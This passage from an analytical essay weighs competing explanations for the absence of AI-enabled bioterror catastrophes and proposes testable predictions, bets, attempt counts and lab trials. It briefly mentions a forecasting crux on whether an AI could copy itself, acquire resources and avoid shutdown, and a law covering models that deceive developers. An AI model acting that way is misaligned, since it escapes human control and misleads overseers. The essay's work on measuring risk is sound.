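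The following numbers are invented. Suppose exactly one of the four explanations is the main reason for the absence of catastrophes, and an observer gives each a 25% chance. Suppose also that open-weight models immediately surpass today's best models, and five years then pass without a catastrophe. If the obstacle or low-demand explanation is right, a catastrophe happens once every 250 years on average. If the safeguard explanation is right, protections in the models had been preventing one catastrophe every five years, and nothing else will stop those attacks now. If the not-yet explanation is right, the average wait for a catastrophe is ten years from today.

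| Explanation | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of five quiet years | Onlooker's probability before | Onlooker's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.004 | 98% | 25% | 33% |
| Low demand | 0.004 | 98% | 25% | 33% |
| Safeguard | 0.2 | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| Not yet | 0.1 | 61% | 25% | 21% |

The odds of the obstacle explanation move from even to 2.7 to 1 relative to the safeguard explanation, and from even to 1.6 to 1 relative to the not-yet explanation. The obstacle and low-demand explanations remain tied, and would still be tied after 50 years without a catastrophe, because on these figures both imply the same rate of catastrophes.

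Now suppose supporters of the other two explanations word them more loosely. Supporters of the safeguard explanation credit defences outside the models, which are still in place, so five quiet years have a 98% chance on this view too. Supporters of the not-yet explanation allow an average wait of 50 years, which gives five quiet years a 90% chance. After those five years, the onlooker would have 25–26% confidence in each of the first three explanations and 23–24% in the not-yet explanation, so the quiet years would hardly help to distinguish any two of them.

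Breaking the tie between the obstacle and low-demand explanations requires a different observation. The low-demand explanation doesn't predict how laboratory trials will turn out, so its supporters might give a 40% chance that the next trial will find a large benefit, while supporters of the obstacle explanation might give 10%. If the trial found one, the odds would move from even to 4 to 1 in favour of low demand. A sharp rise in genuine plots would shift the odds towards obstacles. Heuer suggests merging hypotheses that little or no evidence can separate, but these two should stay separate because each makes a prediction that the other does not.

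### Switching after each result

Someone who changes explanations after each new result can fit that result while overlooking earlier ones. For example, a commentator might say the danger is exaggerated because laboratory work is too hard. If a trial then finds that AI helps novices a great deal, the commentator could say instead that hardly anyone wants to attack. If police then disrupt a dozen biological plots, the commentator could credit the safeguards. If a developer then removes its filters and nothing changes, the commentator could go back to saying that hardly anyone wants to attack, even though the plots are evidence against that explanation.

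Someone who switches freely among the four explanations can claim to have expected any of the first six observations in the table. People who fear a catastrophe can do much the same by attributing the danger first to chatbots, then to open-weight models, and then to trained biologists, as each fails to produce an attack.

It is reasonable to move to another explanation when the evidence favours it, but not to carry over all of one's confidence. Suppose the commentator was 80% sure of the obstacle explanation and divided the other 20% equally among its three rivals. If a large benefit in the trial had a 10% chance if the obstacle explanation was true and a 40% chance if any of the others was, the commentator should now be 50% sure of the obstacle explanation and about 17% sure of low demand. Claiming 80% confidence in low demand would go far beyond the evidence. If the new explanation supports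 the same policy with the same certainty, the policy probably did not depend on the old explanation.

### Mixtures whose weights nobody states

A person can also say from the start that all four explanations are partly true. This protects their position better than switching between explanations does, because they never visibly change their mind.

Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, saw the same problem in what he called catch-all hypotheses. In his example, a great power threatens a small neighbour, and analysts have to judge whether it will invade. "No invasion" covers both severe pressure that stops short of war and no severe pressure at all. Grim warnings and military alerts practically rule out the second possibility. When troops then move to the border, analysts who favour "no invasion" can treat this as more pressure, so the troop movement looks almost as likely without an invasion as with one.

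Their reading of the troop movements may be right, but the warnings and alerts should already have lowered their confidence. If they began with a 20% chance of invasion, 40% for severe pressure without invasion and 40% for no severe pressure, ruling out the last would reduce "no invasion" from 80% to about 67%. Staying at 80% would ignore that half of that figure came from a possibility since ruled out. "There will be no AI misuse catastrophe" also combines separate possibilities, because it could be true if laboratory work is hard, attackers are scarce or safeguards are effective.

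Stating the weights would prevent this. Using the invented numbers, someone who gives 40% each to the obstacle and low-demand explanations and 10% each to the other two should put the chance of five quiet years at 88%. Someone who reverses those weights should put it at 59%. A person who says only "a bit of everything" can claim afterwards to have expected either figure.

A mixture can also mean that several causes work together, which is probably closest to the truth. In the earlier example with 200 would-be attackers, the small number of attackers, the difficulty of the work, the safeguards and the short time available all help to explain why no catastrophe has happened. This kind of mixture is the hardest explanation to test, because a change in one factor can cancel a change in another. If investigators discovered 2,000 would-be attackers instead of 200, a supporter could lower their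 estimate of each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% and still expect the same number of catastrophes.

Researchers can test such a mixture only by measuring its parts separately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how wars among lesser powers might affect terrorism, divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. It then rates how likely each is to rise and gives a confidence level for each rating. Ratings such as "realistic possibility" are still hard to score, but evidence about how often attacks succeed could at least contradict the rating for success without any adjustment to the number of attempts.

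### The best and worst wording of each explanation

Whether an explanation can be tested depends heavily on its wording. The numbers and dates in this table are illustrations, and supporters might reasonably choose others.

| Explanation | Most testable wording | Least testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | By the end of 2028, fewer than one in ten novices using the best unfiltered model will complete the whole laboratory process with a harmless virus. | AI cannot replace tacit knowledge. |
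| Low demand | Through 2030, security services worldwide will find no more than two groups or individuals a year who spent at least a month trying to make a pathogen that spreads. | Hardly anyone really wants to do this. |
| Safeguard | Within three years of an open-weight model matching a named closed model in biology, police will find at least five serious plots that relied on it. | Safeguards are part of the reason we are safe. |
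| Not yet | Police will find at least ten failed AI-assisted attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen by the end of 2029, and a catastrophe has a 40% chance by the end of 2031. | It is only a matter of time. |

The obstacle explanation has the best testable wording, because researchers can run the trial when they choose and a single clear result could refute it. But that wording covers only laboratory work, so anyone who thinks release is the main barrier would need to test a different claim. The low-demand wording is nearly as precise, but outsiders could check it only if security services published their findings.

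The safeguard wording is weaker because finding five plots would also fit the not-yet explanation. Finding fewer than five would count against the safeguard explanation, but neither result would show that a particular filter had prevented a catastrophe. The main advantage of the not-yet wording over a bare forecast of catastrophe is that people can check something before the final deadline.

If the not-yet explanation instead counts time from a capability threshold, it has to specify which one. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but the model falls short of the company's threshold for helping experts with novel ones. The count would already have started under the first standard, but this model would not have started it under the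 second.

Moderate predictions can be as hard to test as alarming ones. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This seems to rule out a sudden jump, but almost any gradual increase would fit the prediction, including one that made attacks ten times as common over a decade.

People should also become less confident when they make a vague claim precise, because the precise claim can be false in more ways. Someone who is 90% sure that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic might be only 60% sure that security services will find no more than two serious attempts a year.

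## Commitments and records that could make the explanations testable

A precisely worded prediction can still settle nothing if nobody has agreed who will score it, or what its author will do if it turns out wrong. A precommitment fills these gaps before the evidence arrives. A usable one states:

- the event, defined so that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened
- the date by which it should happen
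- the probability its author gives it
- the source of the data
- the judge who will rule on unclear cases
- what the author will concede if the prediction fails

The concession, a statement of what a person will reconsider if their prediction fails, is the easiest item to leave out. Without it, they can admit the prediction was wrong and keep recommending the same policy with the same confidence.

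### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would kill or injure a million people within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017 for a stake of $400, with the winnings going to charity. The Long Now Foundation (2020), which runs the site and rules on its bets, asks every predictor for an argument, a pledge of money and an end date at least two years away.

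Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Pinker answered that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. The bet therefore set a warning much like Amodei's against a mix of the low-demand and obstacle explanations. The bet did fairly well on some of the six items and badly on others.

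| Item | What the bet stated | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One million casualties from bioterror or bioerror | No test for whether an outbreak was either |
| Date | A six-month period starting by the end of 2020 | No deadline for establishing the cause |
| Probability | None | Even stakes reveal little |
| Data source | Official casualty figures | No source for the cause |
| Judge | The Long Now Foundation | No procedure for a disputed origin |
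| Concession | Money for the winner's charity | No belief that the loser would revise |

COVID-19 easily passed the casualty threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley, writing in the *Spectator* in December 2024, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by that December. Pinker had won if the virus jumped from animals to people, and Rees had won if it leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan.

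Most experts favoured an animal origin when the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021. But the two men recount in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) that they immediately agreed to postpone the verdict because they could not dismiss a leak. By June they thought the bet might never be settled. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, that they had not set rigorous criteria because neither had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous".

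In 2022 they adopted a rule under which Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that COVID-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Ridley went through the list and found almost none likely to give an opinion. Most had expressed no view, he thought the Chinese one would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Such agencies would probably have stayed silent whether or not the virus had leaked, so their silence had a likelihood ratio near 1.

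Pinker wins under the rule, because a matching question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No" in January 2025. Forecasters there had put the chance at 1%. The Long Now Foundation does not seem to have published a ruling by early December 2026. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win the bet, even though he put the probability of a laboratory leak, which would mean Rees had been right, at 0.6.

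Rees would have won if the CIA had been the judge and the deadline had been one month later, because later that January the agency concluded, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence rather than found new evidence, and that it still considered both origins plausible. Pinker would still have won under the original deadline if the judge had been a majority of American intelligence organisations, because Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) also resolved as "No".

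Because the bet counted accidents as well as terrorism, Rees could have won without anyone intending harm. Even a clear win for him would have been little evidence about attackers, and an accident would not have tested Pinker's argument about motive. A bet about misuse catastrophes has to exclude accidents, which makes the dispute over causes harder to settle because investigators would have to establish intent as well as origin.

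### Judges and odds

A much larger bet on the origin of COVID-19 ended without trouble. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in *Open Thread 446* (August 2026) that he had won $250,000 by betting that two more years of evidence would not shift polls of superforecasters towards the laboratory-leak theory. The polls hardly moved. He had kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the outcome.

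Polls are a convenient way to settle a bet because they nearly always return an answer, but this one measured only opinion about the origin. Alexander admits that he was betting at least as much that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. For AI misuse, a small panel with access to the attacker's chat logs and laboratory records would be a better judge. It should have to publish by a fixed date, and the parties should agree beforehand on what happens if it answers "we cannot tell".

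The terms of a bet can also hide how confident each side is. Long Bets requires even odds, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Someone who cared only about winning would take Rees's side if they thought its chance was above 50%, and Rees, who fervently hoped to lose, may not have been even that sure. Suppose Pinker had put Rees's chance of winning at 5% and 2020 had ended with no pandemic. If Rees had put it at 55%, that outcome would have roughly halved the odds on his view relative to Pinker's. If he had put it at 95%, the outcome would have cut them by a factor of 19.

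Uneven stakes are more informative, because someone who will risk $100 to win $25 should be at least 80% sure of winning. People also need to keep the terms where they can find them. In Econlib's *I win a bet that I had forgotten* (2024), a blogger describes winning a bet and telling the loser where to send the cheque, then noticing that a clause at the end of the terms meant the loser owed nothing.

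### When opponents search for a decisive test together

Rees and Pinker never had to say which evidence short of a catastrophe would change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find such evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

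Their views barely converged. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, attributes the worried group's fall partly to outside events, as three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

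One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments. The worried group would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without such a demonstration. Commonly discussed subjects, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, hardly mattered to either side.

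The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about whether researchers could align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but if everyone waits for somebody else to change their mind first, the evidence may never change anyone's view. Having each person write their concession separately would help to prevent this.

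The study concerned human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation from any AI cause, not just misuse. Disagreements about misuse may be easier to narrow, because would-be attackers leave evidence within a few years. But in other fields too, scholars who work with their opponents often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked such scholars whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

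Looking for a single test that suits every side can also backfire. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, an experiment from a joint project by rival theorists of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. Some theories then yield a prediction only with extra assumptions, and their proponents have little confidence in it. A laboratory trial is central to the obstacle explanation, for example, but someone who favors the low-demand explanation can only guess at its result. Giving each explanation its own test therefore seems better than insisting on a shared one.

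### Writing questions that would change minds

The same institute tested whether careful interviewing produces better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would shift their estimates of the risk from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions that could later be resolved as "yes" or "no". Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

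The researchers scored the questions by value of information, the amount that learning the answer should change a forecast on average. A dramatic event scores badly if it is very unlikely. Take someone who gives the not-yet explanation a 10% probability. A catastrophe next year might raise that to 60%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, the average change from learning the answer is about one percentage point. Suppose a laboratory trial has a 40% chance of a result that would raise the 10% to 16%, and a 60% chance of one that would lower it to 6%. The average change is then 4.8 points, so the trial is nearly five times as informative as waiting for the catastrophe. (Average change in points is a simpler measure than the one in the study, but it follows the same idea.)

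Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = .025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. The best, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, still scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible. A question close to misuse, about whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible by 2030, scored 1.4%, and the best popular question scored 0.3%.

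With only eight forecasters, the size of the advantage is uncertain. McCaslin and colleagues asked about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so their rankings may not hold for misuse. Someone who fears a single attack that kills 100,000 people might care much more about plots or DNA orders than these forecasters did. But the method would be easy to apply to misuse, and a simple version would be to ask 20 biosecurity specialists for one or two questions each.

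*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests using forecasting tournaments to track short-run events that anyone can verify and that may precede a catastrophe. For misuse, most of those events are attempts, and nobody can score a forecast of attempts without a reliable count.

### Counting attempts

Without knowing how many users a developer had and what share of their activity it checked, readers can't tell whether a rise in banned accounts reflects rising demand for misuse, a growing company or a more thorough search. Suppose a developer bans 20 accounts for trying to make biological weapons in one year and 60 the next. Over the same period, its users double from 100 million to 200 million, and the share of their activity it checks rises from 20% to 30%. The developer then checked the equivalent of 20 million users in the first year and 60 million in the second, so bans tripled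 while the rate stayed at one offender per million users checked.

The definition of an attempt also has to stay the same. If the developer decides in the third year to include state-employed scientists whose intentions nobody knows, the count may jump even though actual behavior hasn't changed. When the definition needs improving, the developer can publish the count under both versions for a year or two. GovAI's requirement of at least a month of effort would be a sensible start, because it excludes students and journalists who ask a few alarming questions.

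Selected examples, such as Anthropic's five biological cases from September 2026, leave out most of the information needed for a count. Readers cannot tell from them how many accounts the company examined, how many it cleared, how many similar cases it omitted, or what happened to the research after the bans. A useful record would give these numbers every quarter, along with how many users a developer referred to the police and how many of those cases led to charges.

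Two independent lists of plots can be used to estimate how many plots both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. If developers identify 12 serious plots and the police identify ten, with four on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The lists contain 18 different plots, so both missed about 12. The estimate is too low if the police learned of some plots from the developers, because tip-offs inflate the overlap. It also leaves out any type of plotter that neither side can detect, such as a loner who runs an open-weight model at home.

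### What the new state laws require

Laws in three American states could supply part of this record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

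These reports will document disasters better than attempts. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers actual harm, such as deaths that follow the theft of a model's files or harm from a catastrophe that a model helped cause. It also covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is roughly Casper's threshold for a major attack. A banned user, a refused request or a plot that the police stop would normally fall outside the definition.

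We would therefore learn hardly more from years without a misuse incident in California's reports than from years without a catastrophe. A separate duty to report attempts would be more useful, provided it fixed the definition of an attempt and required denominators. Audits like those in Illinois could then check whether a developer had searched for attempts as thoroughly as it claimed. None of this would cover people who download an open-weight model and run it privately, so we would still need records from the police and companies that sell DNA.

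### Repeating the trials

Laboratory trials have clear denominators, since the researchers know how many people took part. Researchers could repeat Active Site's trial with each generation of models and publish forecasts before each result. The tasks, supplies and hours should stay the same so that the results can be compared over time. Each trial also needs a new internet-only group, because the internet changes. If search engines now answer laboratory questions with AI, the internet-only group may be getting help from AI too.

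Repeating trials would partly solve the problem of small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 15%, researchers need about 140 people in each group, nearly twice as many as Active Site had. Two trials of that size would be enough when combined, if they used the same protocol and the models helped about equally in both. The researchers should decide to combine them before seeing either result, or they will be tempted to do so only when the combined result looks interesting.

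Some participants should go beyond the original tasks and take a harmless virus from the purchase of materials to a finished sample. This would test steps that sceptics can now point to as untested after any unfavourable result. Such a trial would take longer and cost more, so it might run once every two years, alongside cheaper trials of single techniques.

### Comparing safeguards without removing them

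Trials measure what AI adds but not what safeguards prevent. Researchers can measure what safeguards prevent by comparing companies that strengthen them at different times. Suppose two equally large companies each have 30 users who spend a month or more on weapons work that they conceal, as judged by one outside panel using the same definition for both. The first company introduces strong filters in March, and the second waits until September. By August the number of these users has fallen to 18 at the first company and risen to 33 at the second.

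A simple comparison would suggest that the filters removed 15 such users, on the assumption that the first company's number would otherwise also have risen to 33. But if the second company's three extra users had moved there from the first, the filters stopped only nine. The panel could use payment details or the wording of requests to look for people who changed services, though it would miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model. Even a perfect count would show only that people stopped using a chatbot for this work, not that they would otherwise have finished a weapon.

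The companies also choose when to act, and may add filters just as they release a stronger model, as Anthropic did in May 2025. A developer could separate the effect of the filters from that of the stronger model by strengthening the filters on an existing model first. If it was going to roll them out gradually anyway, say to one group of customers each week, it could randomize the order. Every customer would still get the new protection, and none would lose existing protection.

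Switching existing safeguards off at random would give a cleaner comparison, but it would be indefensible. Patients in a medical trial agree to the risk, and doctors can stop the trial if too many are harmed, whereas the people who might die in an epidemic have agreed to nothing, and ending the experiment would not stop the virus. In the 2025 expert survey, the median estimate of yearly risk in a world where AI had made novices much more capable was 0.85 percentage points lower with protections. On that figure, one year without them would cause at least 850 deaths on average, and measuring the difference would still take hundreds of such years.

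Researchers can learn more by removing safeguards only for supervised volunteers working on harmless tasks. Active Site did this, and nobody outside its laboratory faced any added danger.

### A model precommitment for each explanation

The predictions below show the sort of wording that makes each explanation testable, with probabilities and judges added. All the numbers are illustrative. The last two columns assume a supporter who starts out 80% sure of the explanation and considers one rival explanation. The fourth column gives the probability of the same prediction under that rival.

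| Explanation | Prediction and deadline | Supporter's probability | Rival's probability | Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | In a trial ending by 31 December 2028, fewer than 10% of novices with the best unfiltered model complete the whole laboratory process with a harmless virus | 85% | 50% | 87% | 55% |
| Low demand | From 2027 to 2030, security services worldwide find no more than eight groups or individuals who spent at least a month trying to make a pathogen that spreads | 90% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
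| Safeguard | Within three years of an open-weight model matching Claude Opus 4 on a fixed set of biology tests, police find at least five serious plots that relied on it | 60% | 15% | 94% | 65% |
| Not yet | By 31 December 2029, police find at least ten failed AI-assisted attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen | 65% | 10% | 96% | 61% |

The trial's preregistered main result would provide the data for the obstacle explanation, and Britain's AI Security Institute could judge whether the researchers had followed the protocol. A supporter whose prediction fails would concede that the need for laboratory skill is no longer a reason to leave models unfiltered. They could still argue that releasing a pathogen is the real barrier, but only with a new prediction and date. If nobody runs the trial, the prediction doesn't count either way.

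Checking the low-demand prediction requires access to secret files. A panel of retired judges with security clearance could read them and publish only the number of cases that met the definition and whether the services had searched harder than before. If there were more than eight cases, the supporter would concede that demand is high enough to justify tracking it, and would stop citing the rarity of past attacks as a reason to relax.

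This prediction is a real test of the safeguard explanation, because many people would expect fewer than five such plots. The AI Security Institute could decide when an open-weight model had matched Opus 4, and a panel with access to police evidence could decide whether a plot had relied on that model. A developer whose prediction failed would stop citing years without a catastrophe as evidence that its filters work, but it could keep the filters and describe them as a precaution.

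The not-yet prediction uses the same police evidence, but counts attempts with any AI model. If it fails, its supporter lowers their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2031 instead of moving the date. They would also have to accept the count if some attempts came from bored teenagers who had no chance of succeeding, unless they had defined a serious attempt more narrowly at the start.

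Supporters of the safeguard and not-yet explanations would gain more from being right because their rivals consider these predictions unlikely. Supporters of the obstacle and low-demand explanations have made safer predictions and would gain only seven or eight percentage points. They could take a larger risk by predicting, for instance, that fewer than 3% of novices will finish.

### Who has to prove what

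Most of these tests would take until 2028 or later, and governments have to act before then. They could take precautions in the meantime. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, a response to experiments in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026) argues for building layers of defence before the capability for AI-enabled bioweapons is undeniable or, worse, demonstrably effective. On this view, anyone who wants to leave a plausible danger unguarded has to show that it is small.

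The virologist Angela Rasmussen puts the burden of proof on the people who warn of danger. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) calls the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says that people usually turn to them when they have no evidence. This is a fair criticism of scenarios that give no probability or date. It is weaker against laboratory trials and police files, which are evidence, though not proof.

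She also points out that virologists already work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. These rules apply even without proof that a particular laboratory will start an epidemic, because the harm would be severe and the precautions are tolerable. Guerra's reasoning about AI is similar.

The two answers partly concern different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. 1/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but you might answer 4/6 if they ask whether one could. CSET calls these measures belief and plausibility, and argues that both matter in AI risk because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. An evidence-first official looks mainly at belief, and a precautionary one looks mainly at plausibility.

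The evidence required for a restriction should depend on how burdensome it is and whether officials can undo it. Officials could cite a plausible catastrophe to justify almost any restriction, even one that could plausibly cause deaths by delaying a vaccine. But a government that demands proof that AI-assisted attacks will happen may get it only from an attack. Checking DNA orders is fairly cheap, is useful against attackers who don't use chatbots, and can stop at any time, so a plausible danger is sufficient reason to require it. Closing off a whole area of biology to researchers, or banning open-weight models, would need much stronger evidence, because the burden would be large and some of the lost work would be hard to recover.

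An expiry date can keep a precaution from becoming permanent without evidence. For example, a government might restrict advanced biological help from AI until the end of 2029, and renew the rule only if a trial of the whole laboratory process had found a large benefit from such help or the police had uncovered plots that relied on it. The same law would have to fund the trial, so that the rule could not lapse just because officials had neglected to run it.
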